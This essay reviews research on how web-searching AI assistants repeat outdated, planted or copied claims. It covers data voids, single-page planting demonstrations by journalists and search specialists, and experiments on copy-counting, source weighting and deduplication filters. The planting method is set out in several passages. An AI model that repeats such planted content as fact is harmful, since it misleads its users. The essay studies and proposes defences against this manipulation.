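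Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Some of that gap could arise because models skip reading pages for certain kinds of question. Walters and colleagues also tried placing the right Wikipedia page in the prompt. When Google's Gemma 4 had to find the page itself, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. With the page in the prompt, it accepted none. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still made 8 errors with the page, down from 16 in 49.

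Most answers were still correct, and the errors concerned old facts rather than guesses. Errors may be more likely with guesses, since a snippet can leave out the words that mark a claim as a guess.

Search engines had this problem before they had AI answers. In November 2017, after a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link him to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek ran a headline that called Antifa responsible for the murders but ended "According to Far-Right Media". *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) recounts that the results page cut the headline off after "Murders", which left the accusation without its source.

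### Data voids

The false story spread partly because almost nobody had written about Sutherland Springs before the attack. People who searched for the town ran into a data void, a term Golebiewski coined in 2018 while working at Microsoft. Google later used it to describe the question about eating rocks.

Golebiewski and boyd also give the quieter example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a small community in Texas. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page of results consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town. Somebody could fairly easily get a new article about the place onto that first page with a little search optimisation.

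The charge should be strongest in voids like these. On a well-documented subject, search can return pages by people who know the subject alongside a guess, and a model can often recognise the error from its training. In a void, there may be no such pages and nothing in the training data. A person looking at a list of obscure blogs might notice that something was odd, but an assistant turns the same blogs into ordinary prose.

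A search can return many pages that contain almost no information. Before a product launch, for example, thousands of people may want a release date that only the maker could give, and websites will publish pages to meet the demand.

Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting bad pages won't solve the problem, because new ones can replace them, and that somebody has to provide good pages. That would work for Harrold-Oklaunion. But when nobody knows the answer yet, the best possible page is one that explains this, and it has to compete with pages that appear to answer the question.

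Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, 2026) measured how easily one page can fill a data void. They constructed 56 voids, published a single page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Of the responses, 31% included material from the planted pages or a link to them. The rate was 42.3% when the page was on an established website or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to search engines.

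The assistants attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they used, and roughly one response in five passed it on without a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. The test assumes that somebody has already prompted the user to search for the planted term, so it doesn't measure how often people make such searches.

Sources differ on whether Russian propaganda gets into chatbot answers through sheer repetition or through data voids, which are gaps in credible coverage. Lawfare describes stories that spread across fringe websites until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to results quoted by the University of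 Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence that flooding the web was responsible, and thought that data voids could explain the references.

That study was small, and the two explanations are compatible. A hundred copies of a false story are unlikely to reach the top results if several major news organisations have covered the same event, but they may fill those results if none has.

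### Planted stories

The best-known demonstrations come from people who published an invented claim and waited to see whether AI assistants would repeat it. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own little-visited website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked Germain first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the article's claims, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

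Germain also made up a list of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, an AI Overview credited a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland with using hoops to direct traffic. The subject of hot dogs was an almost complete void, and Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's record of public interest in it was a flat line.

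Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a specialist in search optimisation, who ran a similar test. In January 2026 Ray published an AI-generated article about a Google ranking update that hadn't happened. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". *The AI Slop Loop* reports that within 24 hours an Overview was repeating the story, including the pizza detail, although no other website had made the claim. ChatGPT also repeated it, but with a note that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray also quotes the BBC's report that Claude wasn't fooled by the hot dog story.

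Ray's blog shows why rating sources by type can mislead. Informed comment on Google's updates normally appears on specialists' blogs, so an assistant had some reason to trust this one. But Google announces its own updates, so the absence of an announcement should have counted heavily against the story. Only ChatGPT mentioned that absence, which is the same kind of evidence as the maker's notice in the launch-date example.

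Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to lower-quality results and that it was working to stop Overviews from appearing in such cases. It had responded similarly in 2024, when an Overview recommended glue to stop cheese sliding off a pizza. A spokesperson said then that the false results came from "generally very uncommon queries" (Fortune, 2024). Google has since tightened its policy on manipulating AI results, according to ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation*.

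Google has a point about rarity, since hardly anyone will ask which reporter eats the most hot dogs, but Germain also found companies influencing answers about health products and personal finance. He cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind cited a company's blog post that ranked the company itself first. Those are ordinary questions, and the companies have an obvious reason to rank themselves first whether or not they deserve it.

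These tests are good evidence that an assistant can take one page at face value, but much weaker evidence about repetition. Germain's hot-dog contest, Ray's update and the satire behind the Overview on eating rocks each began as a single article. When the assistants first repeated the two planted stories, there were no copies they could have mistaken for separate sources.

Repetition may have helped Germain's false claim persist. After the BBC story appeared, the Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos published a rival article naming herself champion, but the assistant she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. That is a guess about a single case, and Germain's page also had the advantage of being online first.

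A test with several planted pages is harder to interpret. The software company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, gave it a website and later published three conflicting accounts of it elsewhere. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Ahrefs then asked eight AI products 56 questions. Gemini's first answers expressed doubt that the company existed. After the new pages appeared, its answers confidently stated that Xarumei employed about nine people in Portland, Oregon. The two versions of ChatGPT mostly followed Xarumei's own FAQ, citing it in 84% of their responses.

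Ahrefs concluded that the most detailed story wins. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal objected that 49 of the 56 questions assumed things that might be false, such as the existence of a defect rate. The company also mostly declined to give details on its own page, so only the invented accounts answered the questions. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of whether assistants prefer truth to lies, but it makes the result more relevant to speculation, because people who are guessing will readily answer questions that people who know often can't or won't. The planted accounts contradicted one another, so the test doesn't show how assistants respond when sources agree.

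### When an answer becomes a source

Ray's other case is a closer example of repeated speculation becoming apparent knowledge, because nobody seems to have planted the false story as a test. In 2025 Ray asked Perplexity for recent news about search, and it reported a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that had never happened. Perplexity cited two blog posts from marketing agencies, which Ray judged to be AI-generated, and the story spread to other websites. Months later, by Ray's account, ChatGPT and Google's AI products still described how the update had changed search rankings.

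In Ray's "working theory" of how this happens, an AI system invents a detail while writing an article. Other websites that use AI to find and rewrite new articles copy the detail. An assistant then searches for the subject, finds several pages that repeat the detail and states it as fact. If somebody publishes that answer, the next assistant can retrieve it as another report.

Repeating this loop adds no evidence, because the software would rewrite a false article as readily as a true one. But each repetition can make a claim look better supported, because it adds pages and the rewording hides their common origin.

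Asking a second assistant may not help either. If both search the same index, they can find the same pages, and their agreement is then no more independent than if two gadget sites had rewritten the same post. Ray notes that many people believe ChatGPT uses Google's results.

Ray saw parts of the loop happen. Before Google's real March 2026 update had finished, several AI-generated articles announced its "winners and losers" without naming a single website. The article about the pizza also spread beyond Ray's blog through news feeds and automated copying, so Ray deleted it.

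Ray's account doesn't establish how much the copies contributed. A single page was enough to put the pizza story into an Overview, so the two agency posts might have been enough for the "Perspectives" update without any of the later rewrites. To measure the loop's effect, researchers would need to plant a harmless false claim, record each new page that repeats it, and ask assistants about it at every stage. They would also need a matching claim that they kept from spreading. If assistants repeated the first claim more often or more confidently as its copies multiplied, but did not do the same with the second, the difference would be the effect of the loop.

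Even if the first page causes most of the harm, copies can matter because they make an error harder to remove. Ray could delete the planted article, but not the versions that other websites had already based on it.

Better searching can keep some of this material out. When Ray asked a paid version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, about the March update, it added the names of two recognised specialists to its queries and limited some searches to their pages. Ray thought it gave better answers than the free version. This approach works only when someone outside the company has real evidence, such as specialists' measurements of which websites gained or lost visitors after an update. Outside specialists have no such evidence for a product's launch date if its maker hasn't chosen one.

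## Whether models count copies as confirmations

To find out whether extra copies of a claim make a model more confident in it, researchers need an experiment that changes only the number of copies.

Before testing whether models count copies as confirmations, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much copying there is in the news. A program compared the openings of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, looking for shared runs of five words, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so many copies' partners were missing, and the program can't recognise reworded copies.

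Most of this copying is ordinary newsroom practice. Of 150 linked pairs the researchers classified, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 carried syndicated material and 8 reproduced the same press release. Another 27 were false matches, in which the program had picked up shared text such as login pages.

### Three copies against one report

For the main experiment, the researchers invented people, facts about them and news outlets to report the facts, so that the answers could not be in any model's training data. A typical claim was that someone called Ta Tasken was born in Lima. The researchers kept a list of which facts counted as true, and 80 of the claims contradicted it. They showed four models these false claims, accompanied by different numbers of reports, and asked whether each was true.

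| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of false claims each model accepted. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1%. Three identical copies under different outlet names had a very large effect on Llama 3.2 and phi4, small models from Meta and Microsoft. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, with 22 claims moving up and 12 moving down, but the rise was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate had little room to rise.

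Accepting one report may be reasonable, since newspapers usually get people's birthplaces right. Becoming more confident after seeing identical copies is harder to defend, because the copies add only whatever checking the editors did before reprinting. But a choice between "true" and "false" can exaggerate an increase in confidence, since a move from 49% to 51% reverses the model's answer.

The researchers also allowed the answer "Unsure". phi4 then answered "True" for 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 11% to 59%, a much bigger jump than in the forced choice, so its modest rise in the table probably understates how much the copies affected its answers.

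Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, so they weren't quite counting copies. For phi4, the length of the prompt doesn't explain the drop, because it still accepted 93% of claims when the researchers padded three copies with seven unrelated reports. Perhaps ten identical texts look suspicious.

When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the variety of outlet names rather than to the repetition. When six gadget sites rewrite one forum post, the copies appear under six different outlet names.

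### Reworded copies and divided pages

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 100% of claims when the three reports used different words and 76% when they were identical. This may be reasonable, since three differently worded reports might come from three reporters who each did their own reporting, and nothing in the prompt ruled this out. But six rewrites of one forum post can look just like independent reports, so a model that discounts only identical text will count them as new evidence.

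*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), which used 1,635 controversial questions and about 15,000 documents, reports that paraphrasing one argument can persuade a model more than adding distinct, independent support. A model that merely overlooked the paraphrases' common origin would give them the same weight as independent support, so miscounting alone can't explain the result. Several versions of one argument may be easier to follow than several different arguments.

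A page can also have more influence on a model's answer when the search system splits it into several records. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, took four 40-word passages from one document and gave them to four small open models as either one record or four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the passages raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the material. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

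Some of this effect came from formatting, since every extra record added its own header and identifier. When Liu and colleagues held those equal, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. All 16 still pointed the same way, though 4 could have been chance. Search systems routinely split pages, as Cattan and colleagues did when they cut articles into overlapping passages. If a system passes on three passages from one forum thread, the model may count the thread's author as three sources.

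Liu and colleagues also wrote short texts in different genres, all from a single promotional brief for a fictional product. Presenting the texts as four records instead of one shifted three models toward the product by 10 to 27 points and the fourth, Mistral-7B, away from it by 4 points. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the model.

### When the prompt says which reports share a source

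These results come from small models and from Gemini models much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They also measure two abilities together, noticing that reports share an origin and giving their agreement the right weight. When the prompt states the common origin, a model only has to weigh the agreement, and the best recent models can do that almost perfectly.

Shao and colleagues showed this by turning their set-up into puzzles with two sources and three reports from each. Any single report is again right 65% of the time. The prompt specifies the starting probability, which reports share a source, and how the reports arise, including the correlation between reports from the same source. The model replies with a probability, which the researchers compare with the correct one.

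On 2,976 puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 missed the correct answer by more than a tenth of a percentage point only twice, and GPT-6.1 Sol only once. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run with its reasoning mode off, gave agreement too much weight at every level. When three reports from a source were perfect copies, and so worth one report, Haiku treated them as worth about 2.9.

GPT-6 Luna, also with reasoning off, made roughly the opposite error. It tended to stay near the starting probability, whatever the reports said.

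The correct numbers depend on information that no web page supplies. In a follow-up with 998 of the puzzles, Shao and colleagues withheld the correlation and described the dependence in words. Opus matched the fully informed answer in 32% of the puzzles and Sol in 44%, down from 100% for both. Some drop was inevitable because the models no longer had the numbers behind that answer. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus slightly overcounted three agreeing reports, giving them a weight of 1.86 instead of the correct 1.70. However, the researchers still told the models which reports shared a source.

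Stating the origin doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional disputes in which messengers pass on records such as photographs and logs. In one part of the test, they repeated a report, then had a second messenger relay the same record, and finally gave that messenger a separate record, which is the only change that adds evidence.

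| Model | Same report repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +3 | +1 | +75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17 | +10 | +27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23 | −1 | +42 |

Each number is the further shift in the model's choices, in percentage points, on the 300 most tightly controlled disputes. GPT-5.4 responded almost entirely to the new evidence. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two empty changes together moved its choices as far as the separate record did. It correctly answered 97% of direct questions about where the messages came from and how good the evidence was, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain this result.

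GPT-6 Sol's result depended on the arrangement. In another part of the test, where the sources also had better or worse track records, separate records changed its choices by less than 1 point. A good score on one set of puzzles about source dependence may therefore be a poor predictor of the score on another.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in medicine, where one trial often produces several papers. For example, STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, produced a main paper and a later analysis, while a separate trial, ARISE, produced a third paper. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the other two papers was independent of the main STRIVE paper, and it chose the ARISE paper all ten times. When they asked it in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it labelled the later STRIVE paper "independent corroboration"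 all five times.

The same thing happened with the other two treatments in that part of the study. GPT-5.5 handled word-for-word repeats correctly, so the problem was with papers that reported new content from the same trial. A second analysis of a trial can add useful detail, but it can't correct a fault in the trial itself, such as an unlucky sample of patients.

Krishna and colleagues tried a simple remedy, labelling each paper with its trial and telling the model to combine evidence trial by trial. For two further treatments, this reduced how often GPT-5.5 made the error from four calls in five to none, and the model still counted papers from separate trials as additional evidence. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the error every time. The tests covered only a handful of cases, and repeating calls with the same input shows only that an answer is stable, so these results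 don't establish how common the error is.

### Telling a model to count each source once

As a more direct remedy, Metales and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and amounted to one source.

| Model | 3 copies | 3 copies with the note | 10 copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 71% | 74% | 51% |
| phi4 | 90% | 82% | 57% |
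| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 0% | 0% |

The note made no significant difference to the two small models. It cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero, which is an overcorrection, because the model had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report and three copies of a report are at least as much evidence as one. With the note, Gemini also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was bad rather than as information about the number of sources. When "Unsure" was available, it gave that answer every time, which is easier to defend.

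Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded much more to notes that cast doubt on a claim than to notes that supported it. A false note saying that the copies were independent didn't increase acceptance, but a note saying that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut acceptance from 100% to 36%. This asymmetry helps the model reject falsehoods, but it could also lead the model to reject true news if someone wrongly labels independent reports as copies.

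A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction, worked about as well as the note on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 1% of the claims. The table worked better than the note on Gemini 2.5 Flash (49% accepted) and Llama 3.2 (42%), but neither worked on phi4. So labelling origins may be a better default than telling a model what to conclude from them.

Shao and colleagues tested the most natural instruction, to count each source once, by telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest. The table compares the weight Haiku gave to three agreeing reports with the correct weight, and shows how the instruction changed two models' errors. The error is the average squared gap between the model's probability and the correct one, so a plus sign means the instruction made the model less accurate.

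| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Haiku 5.5's weight | Change in Opus 5.5's error | Change in Haiku 5.5's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | +0.044 | +0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | +0.023 | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | +0.012 | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0 | −0.0302 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's results were almost identical to those of Opus. Both models followed the instruction to count each source once, which made their answers wrong when the reports were independent. Suppose the starting odds are even and all six reports support the claim. At a correlation of zero, the six reports are independent even though the prompt groups them under two sources, and together they justify a probability of 97.6%. Counting each source once discards four of the reports, and the remaining two justify only 77.5%. Both models had given the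 right answer before they received the instruction.

Using the earliest report also increases the loss when a source's reports disagree. If the first says no and the next two say yes, the rule records a no. Taking each source's majority view instead would cut the average loss at zero correlation by more than half, from 0.045 to 0.019.

Haiku did better with the instruction when the dependence was strong, because it had been overcounting badly, and did worse when the dependence was weak. Luna did a little better at zero correlation, although it mostly didn't follow the rule. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on how the model would have answered without it.

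A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku little where Haiku most needed help. Gao, Li and colleagues found in *Copies or Sources?* (2026) that source statements have a small drawback. According to Shao and colleagues, such statements can reduce the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or roughly 1 to 3 percentage points when starting from even odds.

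On the web, an instruction to count each source once must also define "source." If each website is a source, three separately reported articles from one newspaper count as one, while six gadget sites repeating one claim still count as six. The rule works only if somebody has already traced each claim to its origin.

### Finding a common origin that no page declares

The results from Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are strong evidence that the best models no longer need to be taught how to discount copies. But Shao and colleagues deliberately disclosed the dependence between sources, Zhang and colleagues described where each record came from, and Krishna and colleagues supplied trial identifiers in the tests where GPT-5.5 improved. None of these experiments gave a leading model ordinary search results and asked it to work out who had copied whom. Krishna and colleagues identify the medical version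 of that problem, grouping papers from ordinary publication details, as the next question.

Sometimes the text alone doesn't show whether one page copied another. Liu and colleagues prove that a rule which reads only the text can always recover the true grouping if and only if no two situations with different groupings produce the same text. A fixed rule gives the same answer whenever it reads the same words, so if situations with different groupings could produce those words, it must be wrong about one of them. Two pages that say "The device ships in March" might come from two employees who had each seen the schedule, or from one person who guessed and another who copied the guess. A model reading only those pages can make a good guess about which happened, but it can't be sure.

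Real articles usually contain more clues, and Metales and colleagues tested how well some of them reveal copies. Their program for matching shared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original. It linked none of the 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten, and did no better with rewrites by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Software can therefore hide a copy from this kind of check at almost no cost.

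A second test compared names, numbers, dates and quotations instead of wording. Someone who rewrites an article usually keeps these, while a reporter who investigates the same event tends to bring in a new witness or figure. The test flagged a later article as a copy if less than 40% of these items were new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. When the researchers told phi4 to add a few invented details, the catch rate fell to 74%.

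The test did far worse on derivative articles from real news coverage. It flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of differently worded articles that shared a source, such as an agency story or a press release. Journalists who rework a press release often add background and figures, which make the article look independent. Gadget sites probably do the same when they pad out a rumour with last year's prices and specifications.

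Comparing meaning instead of words doesn't clearly solve this. Liu and colleagues found that methods based on shared wording missed every link between their promotional texts, while a standard measure of sentence similarity separated those texts from independent ones. But they had built the promotional texts from regular templates, which made the job easier. On real news, Metales and colleagues found that independent reports of an event score nearly as high for similarity to the original as rewrites do; two honest reporters at the same press conference will write much the same story.

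Journalists trace a story's origin using evidence such as agency credits, newspaper ownership, and the order in which articles appeared. Some of this evidence is available to an assistant in principle, but trimming an article can remove its credit line, and the date a page was last updated may not show who published first.

Information about a claim's origin can also get lost when one model passes its findings to another. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests research systems in which one model searches and writes a short briefing, and a second model writes the answer without seeing the sources. In one version, the first model also labels the sourcing of the main finding as independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting or unknown. Such a label would pass on the fact that the talk of March rests on one post, provided the first model had identified this. In this test, the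 search results list which other results they cite, which most web pages don't do.

Adding more models doesn't replace that work. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several AI agents read the same feed and judged a rumour by majority vote. They accepted it more than half the time. Acceptance also stayed above half when another model reviewed their conclusions, even though the reviewer could see the original material. The paper suggests that agents should record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections they added themselves.

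### Removing copies before the model reads them

A program that can identify copies can remove them so that the model doesn't have to weigh them. Metales and colleagues tested this in a system that keeps learning from the news. A judge model reads the reports of each claim and decides whether the system should learn it. A filter groups reports that appear to be copies and shows the judge only the earliest from each group.

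In the most realistic version, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both copy detectors on the articles. The table shows the share of false claims each judge accepted.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
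| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two sources that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

These are large improvements, but the result for reprints overstates how well the filter works, because the same program had found those reprints in the first place. The rewrites are a fairer test. No copy detector can fix the problem in the last row, where two sources agree on a falsehood but write their own articles, because there is no copying to detect.

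The filter also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept both true and false claims, so removing it lowered acceptance of both.

In an earlier simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with at least three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the truths, because many true stories had just one or two reports. Requiring two separate groups let in 57% of the copied falsehoods and half of the truths. That 57% is roughly what chance predicts. A detector that misses each copy 8% of the time will miss at least one of ten copies 57% of the time, and the missed copy then looks like a second source.

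The filter helped the stronger judges less in that simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 63% of the copied falsehoods without the filter and 47% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 75% to 65%. Flash already accepted most claims after one report, so removing the others changed little. The same problem could arise with the launch rumour. A perfect filter would remove the six rewrites of the forum post, making the manufacturer's notice much harder to overlook. But a model that gives as much weight to an anonymous post as to the manufacturer could still answer "March".

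## Whether models weigh who is speaking

Once the copies are removed, the model still has to weigh the forum user's word against the maker's. The third claim is that models give weak sources too much weight.

A source can be weak in reputation, access to the facts, or relevance to the question, and still be strong in the others. A national newspaper has a good reputation, but its technology reporter may know nothing about this launch. A factory worker who packs the devices has no public reputation but may have seen the schedule. A page headed "When does the device ship?" is highly relevant to the question, whoever wrote it.

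In the earlier calculation, the weight of a report depended on *r*, the probability that this source gets this question right. *r* depends largely on the source's access to the facts and its honesty. A source's reputation reflects its average accuracy on many other questions, so it is a reasonable estimate of *r* when nothing better is available. Search systems select pages mainly by relevance, which is no guide to *r*.

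### Relevance without names

Early research on what persuades models did not consider who was speaking. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave five models pairs of web passages with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They scored each passage by its win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it, and then edited passages to see what changed the score.

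Starting a passage with the words "The following text is about the question" and the question itself raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone made little difference or lowered the win rate. Even before editing, passages that closely matched the question tended to win, except with GPT-4.

The models had little information about credibility, so this finding is weak evidence that they ignore it. The researchers supplied no web addresses, dates or page headings, and told the models to use only the text provided. Dates alone would have explained some of the disagreements, such as the one between a passage describing the decline of Florida panthers and another describing their recovery. Later researchers added names, addresses and reliability ratings, and found that models do respond to them, though they often give them too much or too little weight.

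### Repetition against rank

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Each question came with two tables of facts about something invented, such as a person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were equally plausible. The tables' sources were also invented, so no model could have learned about them in training. They included government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users with handles such as @GrantedMortal7505.

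The model had to choose answer A or B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability that it gave to each letter, first without source labels and then with them:

preference for A's source = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

If a model gives A 50% without labels, and 70% when a government agency vouches for A and a newspaper for B, its preference for the agency over the newspaper is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the unlabelled figure removes any tendency to favour A itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer for its position.

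The models largely agreed in ranking government first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether the individuals appeared under their own names or social media handles. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 preferred a fact with any source to one labelled "No source available". They also all preferred newspapers with larger circulations to those with smaller ones, and social media users with more followers to those with fewer.

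So these models weigh who is speaking, at least by type of source, but repetition could reverse the ranking. The researchers set a government agency's claim against one from social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways.

| How the users' claim appeared | Users | Copies of the table | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
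| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |
| Two users, both named on one table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |

Every model came to prefer the social media claim in the first two arrangements, but the models kept their preference for the government in the third.

The comparison separates the effect of adding a speaker from the effect of repeating the text. When the table appears twice, having two users present it instead of one adds only about 4 points to the shift. Printing the table a second time adds about 28 points when there are two users. Nearly all of the apparent majority effect therefore comes from repeating the text, much like the illusory truth effect in people.

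This is nearly the opposite of what the models should do, because a second user, unlike a second copy, may add evidence. However, the shift in the third arrangement may be small because a second name in a table's header is easy to overlook.

Llama 3.2 behaved differently in an experiment described in the previous section, where it accepted none of the false claims that a single outlet had printed three times. In that experiment it could reject a claim outright, but here it had to choose between two unfamiliar facts. Repetition may count for more when the model has so little other information.

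The test's main weakness is that it forced the models to choose an answer, without reasoning step by step or reporting their confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) makes a similar point about existing work on sources, most of which records only a model's choice, its accuracy or a single probability. When Schuster and colleagues allowed the answer "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking. But the researchers didn't test whether a model that reasons about its sources would overcome the effect of repetition.

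Researchers tried instructing the models to identify which sources supported each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This moved the models back towards their original ranking, but in most cases didn't fully restore it. The instruction helped more when one user had repeated a claim than when two users agreed.

Training worked better. The researchers started with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and kept an unchanged copy of it as a teacher. They then trained a second copy, the student, to minimise this quantity:

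0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on ordinary questions. The second term, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

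The training used newspapers and named individuals, and the test used governments and social media users, so the student couldn't succeed by memorising types of source. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction, from 45.9 points to 9.55, came when government claims were set against unattributed ones. In that comparison, the student kept 72.5% of the teacher's original preference for the government.

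The method makes a model consistent with its own earlier ranking, whether or not that ranking was sensible. Schuster and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their simple setting. Neither remedy has been tested in the same way on the web, where copies are reworded.

### Knowing that a source is poor and using it anyway

*What Counts as Evidence?*, the study of fictional disputes in the previous section, distinguishes three ways a model could fail to weigh a source. It could miss a cue, recognise the cue without acting on it, or act on it but respond more strongly to something else, such as repetition or the order of the reports. These failures need different remedies. For example, telling a model that fan fiction is unreliable won't help if it already classes fan fiction as unreliable.

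Ahdritz and Kleiman designed the SMeL Test around that difference. They had GPT-4o write pages about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular websites. The sites ranged from Encyclopaedia Britannica to Reddit, a fan fiction site and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. Each page carried the address of the site it imitated, and the prompt told models to discard untrustworthy sources.

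In the first task, a model read 15 irrelevant pages and one unreliable page that answered a question, and should have declined to answer. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable page disagreed slightly about a number. In the third, the model wrote a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable page, and had to leave out the claim that only the unreliable page made. The table gives failure rates for 4chan pages, with Britannica as the reliable source in the second and third tasks.

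| Model | Repeated 4chan when it had the only answer | Failed to give Britannica's answer | Let 4chan's claim into the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They did much better when two pages disagreed, apparently because they could write down a judgement of each source and refer back to it. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that reasoning models did better on all three tasks, but in these figures only Gemini clearly did. In the summaries, o3 used the 4chan claim about twice as often as GPT-4o.

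All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. Gemini's plan for one summary described fan fiction as "not a factual source". Its draft still included a vague sentence about grants for local projects, which appeared only in the fan fiction, and its final version named the fictional grant programme.

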